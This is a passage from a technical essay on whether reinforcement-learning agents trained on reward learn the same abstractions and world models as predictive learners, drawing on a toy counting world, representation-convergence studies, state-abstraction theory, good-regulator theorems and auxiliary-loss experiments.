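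The counting world is a case where prediction and reward should lead to different summaries. If we assume for simplicity that actions are random and that the episode continues after the count reaches four, two frames 100 steps apart in the same episode share almost nothing except shape and colour. The count changes randomly, so its correlation with the starting count is only about 0.002 after 100 steps, and the positions are new in every frame.

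According to Wentworth and Lorell, if a system conserves part of its state over a long period and scrambles the rest, the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent between the early state and the late one. Here the conserved part is an object's shape and colour, which are visible in a single frame that contains the object.

An empty frame doesn't show the shape. Under random actions all nine counts are equally common in the long run, so one frame in nine is empty. If the four shapes are equally likely, the shape carries 2 bits, and a single frame leaves an average of 2/9, or about 0.22 bits, unknown. For a similar problem with dice, Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping the observations. In a block of ten consecutive frames, the chance that all ten are empty is about 1 in 4,600, which reduces the error to about 0.0004 bits.

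By the theorem, any internal variable that makes two distant blocks independent must determine the shape and colour almost exactly. An ideal video predictor needs such a variable, because red triangles now will still be red triangles 100 steps later. Only the count matters for reward, but knowing it doesn't make the blocks independent, since they still share a colour. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that represents only the count.

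An experiment by Yu and colleagues fits this analysis. They trained an encoder to fit the reward and a separate decoder to reconstruct the images from the encoder's output. The decoder couldn't recover the shape, colour or positions. The result was the same when they also trained the encoder to make its own next output predictable. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns observations. A network that predicts only its own encoding can leave colour out of both the prediction and the target.

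A small change to the rules can bring the two summaries closer together. In Yu and colleagues' version, the episode ends just after the count reaches four, so the count never crosses from one side of four to the other. Every earlier frame, even a dark one, shows which side the count is on. "More or fewer than four" is then redundant across the whole episode, and it is exactly what the agent needs to know to choose the best action. Whether an agent learns the redundant variables from reward therefore depends on the environment as well as the learning algorithm.

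### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim of convergence in machine learning comes from measurements of trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures. For a given picture, they found the pictures that the vision model places nearest to it and the captions that the language model places nearest to its caption, then measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that counts as strong agreement.

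Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence, which depend on prediction to different degrees. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Predictive training supplies many tasks, since predicting each hidden patch or missing word is a small problem of its own. A reward can do the same if earning it takes many skills, but an agent with one narrow reward faces far fewer constraints. Theorems about agents with many goals make this more precise. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only systems optimised for many tasks, and that a special-purpose system may find shortcuts or use representations "detached from reality".

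Their own results hint at this. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, overlapped less with language models after further training to classify images. That training used labels rather than reward, but a drop is what one would expect from a narrower objective.

Network capacity also encourages convergence. If some representation is best for an objective, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. This applies to both reward and prediction, but it is only a reason to expect large reward learners to resemble each other. They would resemble predictors only if the two objectives had similar solutions, which they don't in the counting world.

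Huh and colleagues' remaining reason for convergence is that networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly. This preference comes from the network rather than the loss, so it also applies to networks that aren't trained to predict. But it can lead a reward learner to different abstractions from a predictor's. Even the simplest representation that predicts distant frames has to include colour, which the simplest representation that earns the reward leaves out.

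They also prove convergence for an idealised contrastive learner, which learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or at unrelated times. The world in the proof is a sequence of discrete events, and each observation corresponds to exactly one event. When the loss is as low as possible, the inner product of two representations is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

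The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and sentences each match events one to one, the probabilities of occurring together are the same for pictures as for the matching sentences. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on text therefore learn the same inner products, apart from the constant.

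Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the one-to-one assumption is strong. Huh and colleagues tested how much it matters by varying the captions, and found that more detailed captions increased the overlap with vision models.

The proof fails at an earlier step for a reward learner, because the logarithm appears only as the quantity that the contrastive loss trains the network to fit. In the counting world, triangles and disks never occur in the same episode, so the contrastive loss pushes their representations apart. A value learner has to separate two images only if they lead to different returns. Three triangles and three disks lead to the same return, so it doesn't have to separate them.

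### A theorem that recovers the world's variables

The strongest recent result of this kind concerns LeJEPA, a version of JEPA that prevents collapse by making the encodings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA recovers the true variables of certain worlds, up to a rotation or reflection.

The world has $N$ hidden variables $z$, such as positions and speeds, and an unknown process turns them into observations. The learner sees pairs of observations, for example two nearby video frames, whose hidden variables are related by

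$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. Let $h(z)$ be the encoding that the network produces when the hidden variables are $z$. Training minimises the average of $\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2$ while keeping $h(z)$ Gaussian.

The proof splits each output of $h$ into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts, whose correlations between the two views are $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on. With $\rho = 0.9$, the first three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation between the outputs for the two views, so the best encoding is purely linear. Since its outputs must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance, it has to be a rotation or reflection of $z$.

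The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are Gaussian, are independent of each other, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise. It also assumes that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that no non-Gaussian distribution gives the same guarantee when the other conditions hold. They also show that the recovery error grows gradually if training doesn't quite reach the optimum. The counting world doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because shape is a category and positions don't carry over from one frame to the next.

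The proof depends on the correlation between two views, which a reward objective doesn't contain. Under a reward objective, any encoding $h(z)$ from which the agent can compute the required value or action is optimal, even if it curves the variables or drops some of them. Klindt and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows directly from their proof.

One of their experiments suggests that reward can also interfere through the data an agent collects. They trained encoders with the LeJEPA loss on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian process, the encodings matched them with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect recovery. When the images came from episodes of a reward-trained policy, the overall $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5. The policy's data broke several assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. But the loss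 was predictive in both cases, so adding a predictive loss to an agent wouldn't by itself make the theorem apply.

### What the measurements of convergence support

Researchers have argued through 2026 about how much convergence Huh and colleagues' measurements show. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that network width and depth can both inflate similarity scores. Wider networks can look similar even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

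The correction greatly weakened the evidence for global convergence. It reduced the correlation between language-model capability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. By their formula, chance overlap for one pair of layers is only about 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the puzzling score of 0.16 is low but well above chance.

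*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove a real trend because of how it handles the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, corrected CKA kept its original trend with language-model size. They consider global convergence an open question.

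Shi and colleagues also proved that, in a small contrastive model, two learners with different contrastive objectives come to agree on the order of distances, given enough data, but not on the distances themselves. Several of their predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the result may not generalise. Still, if two kinds of prediction can produce different distances, it would be surprising if prediction and reward always produced the same ones.

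Researchers also disagree about where in the network convergence occurs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found it mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. Untrained models were more similar than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612), and the paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Network width distorts CKA, so the size of that gap may be inaccurate.

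*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found convergence nearer the output. For each word or image class, the researchers computed the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. When they rotated a word's direction into the input of an image generator, the object in the picture changed. This is good evidence that vision and language models share more than early processing.

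Another objection is that models converge because they share human data. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they mostly photograph and write about the same things. Two models might both have a concept of a car because people find cars worth recording, whether or not every intelligent system would need one. Combining more datasets wouldn't fully answer this objection, since people also chose their contents and built the instruments that recorded them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations, and suggests that a stronger version may need an analysis based on tasks.

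This objection matters a great deal for reward learners, because an agent that learns from scratch in a simulator has no human photographs or text in common with other systems. If common data explains most of the convergence, there is little reason to expect such an agent to converge with them, though there is more reason if the structure of the world explains it. Comparisons between vision and language models can't show which explanation holds for reward learners, because both kinds of model learned largely from human records. Settling that would require measurements on reward-trained agents.

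### The argument from cheapness

The best argument for extending convergence to reward learners comes from defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis, who argue that an agent's goal makes little difference to the concepts it needs. This argument doesn't use the premises about prediction. In principle an agent could reason about the world in full physical detail, but this might take exponentially more computation or training. It could instead use a summary that doesn't match the world, but then its actions would often fail. They say that an agent needs natural abstractions to reason correctly without so much computation or training.

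Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse running away from a cat. The movement of each of the cat's hairs makes no predictable difference to the mouse, but the cat's position and direction do, and they would matter for many goals other than survival. Even a very strange goal might lead to ordinary concepts, as collecting round pebbles might in Silver and colleagues' example. For example, an agent that had to move one particular atom to one particular place couldn't track doors, instruments and people atom by atom.

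This argument depends on the agent's limited memory and computing power rather than on the training signal. An agent without those limits could earn the same reward without any abstractions, so the reward doesn't require them. Changing the limits would change the pressure to learn abstractions, even if the reward stayed the same. The argument shows at most that abstractions are useful or easy to learn. It isn't a theorem, since nobody has proved that the alternatives require exponentially more resources in general.

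The argument is strong in the counting world. If each object's centre could be on any of the 4,096 pixels, three objects of one given shape and colour could be arranged in about 11 billion ways. An agent that memorised the right action for each image would need a table with at least that many entries, and it would almost never see the same image twice. A rule based on the number of objects is far smaller, so even a learner whose reward signal carries very little information would benefit from forming something like a concept of number.

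But a reward learner has to be correct only about what affects its return, whereas a predictor has to be correct about everything it predicts. Representing the exact count takes about 3.2 bits, and adding the shape takes another 2. A network short of capacity would leave out the shape, since doing so loses no reward. A learner that trains only a policy could represent just whether there are more or fewer than four objects, which takes 1 bit. Pressure to use fewer bits therefore favours the smallest summary that is good enough for the task, which can be narrower than the concept a person would use.

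Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that most systems learn some subset of a common stock of abstractions from the stronger claim that general systems can learn nearly all of them. For example, someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but could learn it from very few examples. Defenders of convergence can accept an agent that counts objects and ignores their colour, because it fits the weaker claim. But the weaker claim is less useful to someone who wants to find a particular concept inside a trained system, such as what the user intends, because the reward may not have made that concept worth learning.

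Training must also be able to find a compact solution. The yes/no rule that depends on 3 of 100 binary digits is compact, but a learner that has found only part of it earns no extra reward. Compactness is a better guide to what an agent will learn when partial versions of an abstraction already earn some extra reward. An agent that can only tell crowded images from sparse ones will remove objects from the crowded ones and add them to the sparse ones, so it will reach four objects sooner than an agent that acts at random. It can then improve its return gradually by learning to count more precisely.

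## What an agent must know to earn reward on one goal or on many

In the counting world, a rule based on the number of objects is easy to learn, but the reward may not require it. The reward requires a distinction only if every agent that ignores it earns less than the best possible return. For an agent with one goal, we can often work out exactly which distinctions the reward requires. There are usually few of them, though an agent with many goals may need far more.

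### Which situations an agent can treat as the same

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ranked ways of grouping situations by how much each one preserves. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next.) Bisimulation is at the top of their ladder. It puts two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each class with the same probability:

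$$R(s,a)=R(t,a), \qquad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'|t,a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and class } C$$

The definition refers to the classes it defines, but one can find them by starting with too few classes and splitting them. In the counting world, we start with images of four objects in one class and all other images in a second. Images of three split off from the second class because adding an object leads to four, and images of five split off because removing one does. Images of two and six split off next, then one and seven. That leaves zero and eight, which separate because adding an object takes zero to one but leaves eight unchanged. This gives nine classes, one for each count. No split depends on shape, colour or position, so bisimulation discards all three.

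The lower rungs preserve less:

| What states in the same class must share | Classes in the counting world |
|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics (bisimulation) | 9 |
| The optimal value of every action | 9 |
| A best action and its value | 9 |
| A best action | 2 |

(The ladder has one more rung, just below bisimulation, for the values of actions under policies other than the best one. It also gives nine classes here.)

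The two classes needed to act optimally are "fewer than four" and "more than four". At four, either action earns the reward and ends the episode, so images of four can go in either class.

The optimal value of a state depends only on how far the count is from four. This gives five classes, a grouping that is not on the ladder. The classes aren't enough to choose an action, because they merge three with five. An actor therefore needs the side of four that the count is on, while a critic needs the distance. Together, the side and distance determine the count, so if one network supplies the representation for both actor and critic, and the policy has become optimal, that representation has to distinguish all nine counts, although neither the actor nor the critic requires this alone.

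Depending on the training method, an agent may need to distinguish more classes to learn a policy than to carry it out. Suppose a value learner acts at random and its representation shows only whether there are more than four objects. From an image of zero to three, adding and removing both lead to another image in the "four or fewer" class. From an image of four, either action earns a reward of 1. The two actions therefore have the same average target, and the learner never learns that adding is better. Putting four in a class of its own fixes this, because adding then sometimes leads to the rewarded class and removing never does. Li, Walsh and Littman proved more generally that Q-learning, the basic value-learning algorithm, can settle on a poor policy if its representation preserves only the best action. A policy-gradient method would not have this problem here, since it uses the return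 from the whole episode, which is higher on average after adding.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues applied a similar idea to models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call two models value-equivalent if both give the same one-step value updates for chosen sets of policies and value functions. In the counting world, a model that predicts red triangles in the top row of every future image is wrong about almost everything, but it is value-equivalent to the true environment as long as it gets the counts right and the chosen functions depend only on counts. Adding policies and functions to the sets rules out more models. If the sets include every policy and every function, only the true environment is left.

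### The bits in an optimal policy

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that an outside observer who sees a finished optimal policy gains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about its environment, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. This quantity is different from reward bandwidth.

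The observer starts by knowing the reward for each state but nothing about the transition probabilities, and treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely. A deterministic policy chooses one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states, so there are $m^n$ policies. In almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal, because two policies tie only if the probabilities happen to make their values exactly equal.

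The other step is a symmetry argument. Suppose policy A is optimal in some environment. If we swap the effects of the two chosen actions in every state where A and B differ, B now produces the behaviour that A produced before, so B is optimal in the new environment. The swap preserves volumes in the space of environments, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the space to $1/m^n$ of its original size, a gain of $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits.

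The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for discounted, finite-horizon and time-averaged returns. A one-step horizon also requires that the agent might start in any state. With $n = 9$ states and $m = 2$ actions there are 512 policies, so the optimal one carries 9 bits. The environment has $nm(n-1) = 144$ free transition probabilities. Recording them in steps of one hundredth would take about 690 bits, so the policy's 9 bits are little more than 1% of that.

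The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state fully, has no memory and follows a deterministic policy that is exactly optimal. It also requires a list of states in advance. Harwood and colleagues later relaxed the uniform prior to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled.

None of this shows that the agent has formed an abstraction. $n \log_2 m$ bits is the length of the policy written as a table with one entry per state, which is the most information any such policy could hold. In an environment drawn at random from a uniform prior, no two states behave alike, so the agent has no states to merge. A useful summary exists only when the environment has regularities, and such environments have essentially no probability under the prior.

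The counting world is one of these exceptions. Its policies tie at four objects, and "add" has the same effect in nearly every state, so swapping the two actions in only some states would break a rule of the world. An observer who already knew every rule except which of two buttons adds an object would gain just 1 bit from seeing the optimal policy. Harwood and colleagues measure how much information a policy contains and make no claim about the form of any internal model.

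### Any grouping is best for some goal

For every way of grouping situations, there is a goal that requires exactly that grouping. This makes the natural abstraction hypothesis harder to defend than if all goals favoured the same few groupings.

Suppose an agent compresses each situation it sees into one of $k$ messages, then has to choose an action using only the message. We divide the situations into $k$ groups in any way we like and assign a different action to each group. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the action assigned to the situation's group, and 0 otherwise. It can earn the full reward only if its message identifies the group. Since there are exactly as many messages as groups, the message can't make any further distinctions. The chosen grouping is therefore the only optimal representation for this reward.

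There are 255 ways to split the nine counts into two groups. One puts zero, three and seven in one group and the rest in the other. A person would find that split hard to describe, but an agent with two messages and a matching reward would need exactly that split. So reward maximisation alone can't make agents with different goals converge on the same abstractions, even if every agent is optimal and has to compress what it sees.

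Defenders of convergence can answer that nobody trains agents on rewards like these. They may well be right, but then convergence depends on which goals people choose and how the physical world limits those goals, and we can't prove it from the nature of reward. Defenders can also point to agents with several goals. An agent that must do well under two rewards has to identify the right group for each, so its representation must be at least as fine as both groupings. As goals are added, the agent has to make more distinctions, and the peculiarities of any one goal matter less.

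### The Good Regulator theorem and its repair

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is much weaker than its title, though people have often cited it as proof that control requires a world model.

Conant and Ashby consider a system in state $S$, a regulator that responds with an action $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. The regulator is successful if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. They show that a successful regulator that doesn't randomise unnecessarily chooses its action as a deterministic function of $S$, and they call this function a model.

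In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objects that the original theorem would count a regulator as a model even if it only copied its input to its output, however complex the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the whole state, so it never has to infer anything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes that assumption and proves that a good regulator behaves as if it had first calculated the probabilities of the system's states from what it could see. But this result covers only the regulator's behaviour. Its internals could be anything that produces the right responses, and in some systems the right response is always the same.

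Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that a model can be trivial and ask what is still true of every successful regulator. In their deterministic systems, an observer picks a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment, such as those where the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good states that the system never leaves once inside.

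The observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in $R$. These beliefs update consistently because, if the current states of the agent and environment are paired in $R$, their states after the next action and sensor reading will also be paired, so the new belief still includes the true state of the environment. This requires no further assumptions about the agent.

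Because the definition is so general, an agent's beliefs depend partly on the observer, and a different choice of good set or of $R$ gives the same agent different beliefs. If the room would stay between 19°C and 25°C whatever the agent did, an agent with one internal state and one fixed action would be a good regulator, and its only belief would be that the room is somewhere in that range. Virgo and colleagues use such trivial models to explain robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. A reward-trained agent that keeps its reward high might also have beliefs in this sense, but that alone would not show that it has rich knowledge.

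Wentworth's repair gets a stronger conclusion by changing the task. The regulator now receives information in two parts. It first sees $X$, which is evidence about the system, and stores some summary $M$ of it. It then receives $Y$, which determines the game it has to play, and it chooses its action from $M$ and $Y$ without being able to look at $X$ again. Wentworth gives four conditions under which $M$ must be a model of the system:

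- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
- Memory is costly, so $M$ holds as little information as optimal play allows.
- The games are varied enough that, for any two different probability distributions over the state of the system, at least one game has a different best strategy under each.

If two pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities for the system's state, then by the last condition some game requires different play after each of them. The regulator's play depends on the evidence only through $M$, so it must store different values of $M$. If the probabilities are the same, the best strategy is the same in every game, and storing different values would waste memory. $M$ therefore differs between two pieces of evidence exactly when the posterior distribution $P(S|X)$ differs, so $M$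 is that posterior up to a relabelling.

In the counting world, what an agent must know depends heavily on the variety of the games. Suppose the agent sees one image, stores a summary, and only then hears which count from zero to eight it should aim for. If its next action can only be to add or remove, it doesn't have to remember the exact count. Five classes are enough for all nine targets, because the agent can store zero and one as the same thing, and likewise two and three, four and five, and six and seven, with eight on its own. For any target, some action is right for both counts in a pair, provided either action is acceptable when the agent is already at the target.

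If we add a third action, "stop", which earns the reward only at the target, the agent's memory has to distinguish all nine counts, because for any two counts there is a target at which the agent should stop in one case and not in the other. The agent still doesn't need to remember shape or colour, because no game's reward depends on them. If some did, it would need to remember those too, since it can't know in advance which game is coming.

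Few agents meet Wentworth's conditions exactly. Training on reward doesn't usually penalize a network for using memory, so the network could meet the other three conditions by storing the whole image. An agent needs the information in $M$ to earn the reward, but the pressure to discard everything else comes from the memory limit, as in the argument from limited resources.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

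*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the best-known result about agents with many goals. It shows that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, since one can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. The paper responds to a long-running view, associated with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that an agent can act intelligently without an internal model because it can always consult the world itself.

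The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from each other, and its transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the state, receives a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy. A simple goal is to reach certain states now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals put simple ones in sequence or give the agent a choice between sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ achieves any goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability.

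A version of the counting world that never ends, and in which adding an object sometimes fails, shows how the recovery works. An outsider wants to know the probability that adding to an image of three objects gives an image of four. The outsider gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to press "add" ten times, each time starting from three objects. One goal is met if at most $r$ of the ten attempts produce four objects, and the other if more than $r$ do. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals.

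If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is about 0.65, so a perfect agent chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6. The chance of at most seven successes is about 0.62, so it switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ is 7. An outsider who sees only this switch can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

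An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth $n$ | Error when $P=0.5$ | Error when $P=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
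| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.0047 |

At a depth of 100, the error bound for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is larger than the probability, so the agent might know nothing about rare events and still meet the standard. Greater depth makes up for a high failure rate. For example, an agent that achieves half the best possible success rate has an error of at most 0.032 at a depth of 1,000 when $P=0.5$.

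The theorem exempts short-sighted agents. If every goal concerns only the next state, even an optimal agent's choices put no limits on any transition probability. To get from three objects to four in one step, the agent has to know that "add" is more likely to work than "remove", but it doesn't need to know whether "add" works 90% of the time or 20%. The theorem of Harwood and colleagues can still apply to a horizon of one step, because learning that one probability is larger than another rules out half of the possible pairs and so provides one bit of information, even though either probability could still be almost anything.

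Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained an agent on recorded sequences of random actions, and made it more capable by using longer recordings. At every level of training the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. The procedure can therefore work when an agent is good at most long goals but not all. The experiment didn't compare different training signals, so it doesn't show that reward in particular led the agent to learn the model.

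An agent can succeed at new goals without knowing everything about its environment. If two variables change at the same time, the transition probabilities are usually consistent with either one causing the other, and the agent can plan just as well without knowing which does. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent must know such causal relations to adapt when the environment itself changes. An agent that can achieve many goals in one fixed environment may therefore know less than one that can adapt to many environments.

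### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that see the full state, which excludes most trained agents. Two extensions in 2026 relaxed both conditions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't hide what it knows by randomising if its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always gets at least half of the best possible success rate, so at a failure rate of one half its choices may show nothing about what it knows. Below that, the agent has to favour the better goal whenever the difference between them is large. The error bound still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a failure rate of 10%, a true probability of 0.5 and $n = 100$ attempts, the error is at most about 0.08.

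Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent must handle. Richens and colleagues use goals that an agent can satisfy through a huge number of sequences. For a deterministic agent, Cifuentes needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences, such as succeeding $r$ times in a row or failing $s$ times in a row. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

The result also holds under partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can still reach every state eventually by moving at random, so its only real decision is the first one, when it chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. To choose well, it has to know the transition probability, though it may never find out whether it succeeded.

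The result depends on two features of the goals. They have no time limit, so the agent isn't penalized for wandering at random, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. The goals also refer to the true states rather than to what the agent observes. If they referred only to observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A reward function can depend on hidden states because the environment computes it, but an agent that sees nothing useful could learn about those states only from the reward.

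Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden states by asking only for knowledge of future observations. The agent faces bets of the form "if you press 'add' twice, will the second image show four objects?" It wins by predicting correctly, and it has to do well only on average over the bets and past histories. (Nayebi also proves a version of the original theorem that requires only a low average failure rate instead of a limit on every goal, and allows random choices.)

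The main result concerns memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the correct answer to a bet is "yes" with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after the other. An agent that remembers which one occurred can win 90% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same after both has to bet the same way, so it wins half the time on average, which is 44% less than it could. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore have a different memory after each history.

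Doing well on simple bets still doesn't require exact probabilities. An agent bets "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so its bets show only whether the probability is above or below one half. To recover the number, Nayebi has the agent repeatedly choose between the bet and lotteries with different known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices reveal the probability to within 0.05.

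Nayebi also proves a convergence result based on success at tasks rather than on prediction losses. If two agents make almost no errors on the same family of bets, and neither remembers more than it needs for the clear-cut ones, each agent's memory is a relabelling of the other's. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to showing that capable agents share their abstractions. But it applies only to agents that face the same family of bets, and something other than the reward has to keep them from remembering more than they need. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws a distinction its tasks never test.

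### Competence, training and internal form

None of these theorems depends on how the agent was trained. They assume an agent that already succeeds and derive what it must know. The same theorem applies to agents trained by imitation, by prediction followed by planning, or by reward alone, provided they perform equally well. The conference poster *General agents need world models* summarises one consequence as "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is easy to misread. The theorem shows that a general agent produced by model-free training would have learned the environment's dynamics along the way, not that such training can't produce one. A sceptic like LeCun could accept this and still expect reward alone to take far too many trials to produce a general agent.

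The theorems also don't specify what form the agent's knowledge takes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and systems that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the transition function that an outsider can calculate from the agent's policy. They note that the existence of this approximation doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

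The theorem also doesn't show that the model exists anywhere as a unit. With 9 states, 2 actions and 100 attempts per goal, the recovery procedure queries the agent roughly 16,000 times, and the agent answers each query with a single action. A large enough lookup table could give all the right answers. In a neural network, the knowledge could be spread across its responses to thousands of goals without being present in the activations for any one of them. A probe trained on those activations might then find no transition probabilities, even though the theorem guarantees that one can recover them from behaviour. Conversely, a probe might easily find the knowledge in an agent that knows the dynamics but plans badly, even though that agent would fail too many goals for the theorem to apply.

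A complete world model is not an abstraction either, because an agent that can pursue goals about every state must keep every distinction between states. If the states in the counting world are whole images, the possible goals include reaching an image with a red triangle in the top-left corner. An agent that succeeds at all such goals has to know how the environment scatters objects, so it can't rely on a summary that keeps only the count. If the goals refer only to counts, a model with nine states is enough. The goals therefore determine which abstraction the agent needs. Having many goals favours the abstractions that people use only if those goals concern the features of the world that people care about, as they might if people wrote the tasks.

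An agent that learns only from the reward for reaching four objects has one goal, so the theorems about many goals don't apply to it. Its finished policy needs only two classes. Anything else in its network, including the exact count, would have to come from how it learned, the network's limits and built-in tendencies, or chance.

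## Experiments that add a predictive loss and measure the agent's score

In the counting world, an agent can earn the full reward with an encoder that separates only two classes of image. But it might learn to do so sooner if it also learned what the images contain from a signal other than reward. Researchers have tested this idea since at least 2016 by giving model-free agents a second training objective, usually predicting something about their own observations, and checking whether they score higher.

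### One encoder, two losses

Most of these experiments share a design. The agent's policy and value estimates depend on each image only through the output of an encoder. A second small network, called a head, takes the same output and attempts a self-supervised task, such as predicting the next image. Training then lowers the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

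The auxiliary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ measures the head's error on its task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that loss. Both losses train the encoder. Echchahed and Castro call this joint training, to distinguish it from pre-training an encoder before the agent starts to learn from reward. The agent doesn't use the head to choose actions, so the auxiliary loss can change its behaviour only by changing the encoder. The control is the same agent with $\lambda = 0$.

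An agent's score is only an indirect measure of what its encoder has learned, so finding out what the encoder contains requires measuring it directly. A perfect score shows that the encoder keeps the distinctions the task requires, but not whether it keeps any others. If an auxiliary loss leaves the score unchanged, the encoder may still have learned a great deal from it. If the score rises, the agent may have benefited from knowing more about the world, or from some other effect of the loss on training.

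### UNREAL, CURL and SPR

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) added three tasks to an actor-critic agent called A3C and named the result UNREAL.

- Pixel control divides the middle of the image into 400 small cells and treats the amount of change in each cell as a reward. A head learns how much change the agent could cause in each cell if it tried. This gives the agent 400 extra rewards per step, all calculated from images it already receives.
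- Reward prediction shows a head three successive frames and asks whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples contain a reward, however rare rewards are in the game.
- Value replay repeats the ordinary value learning on stored experience.

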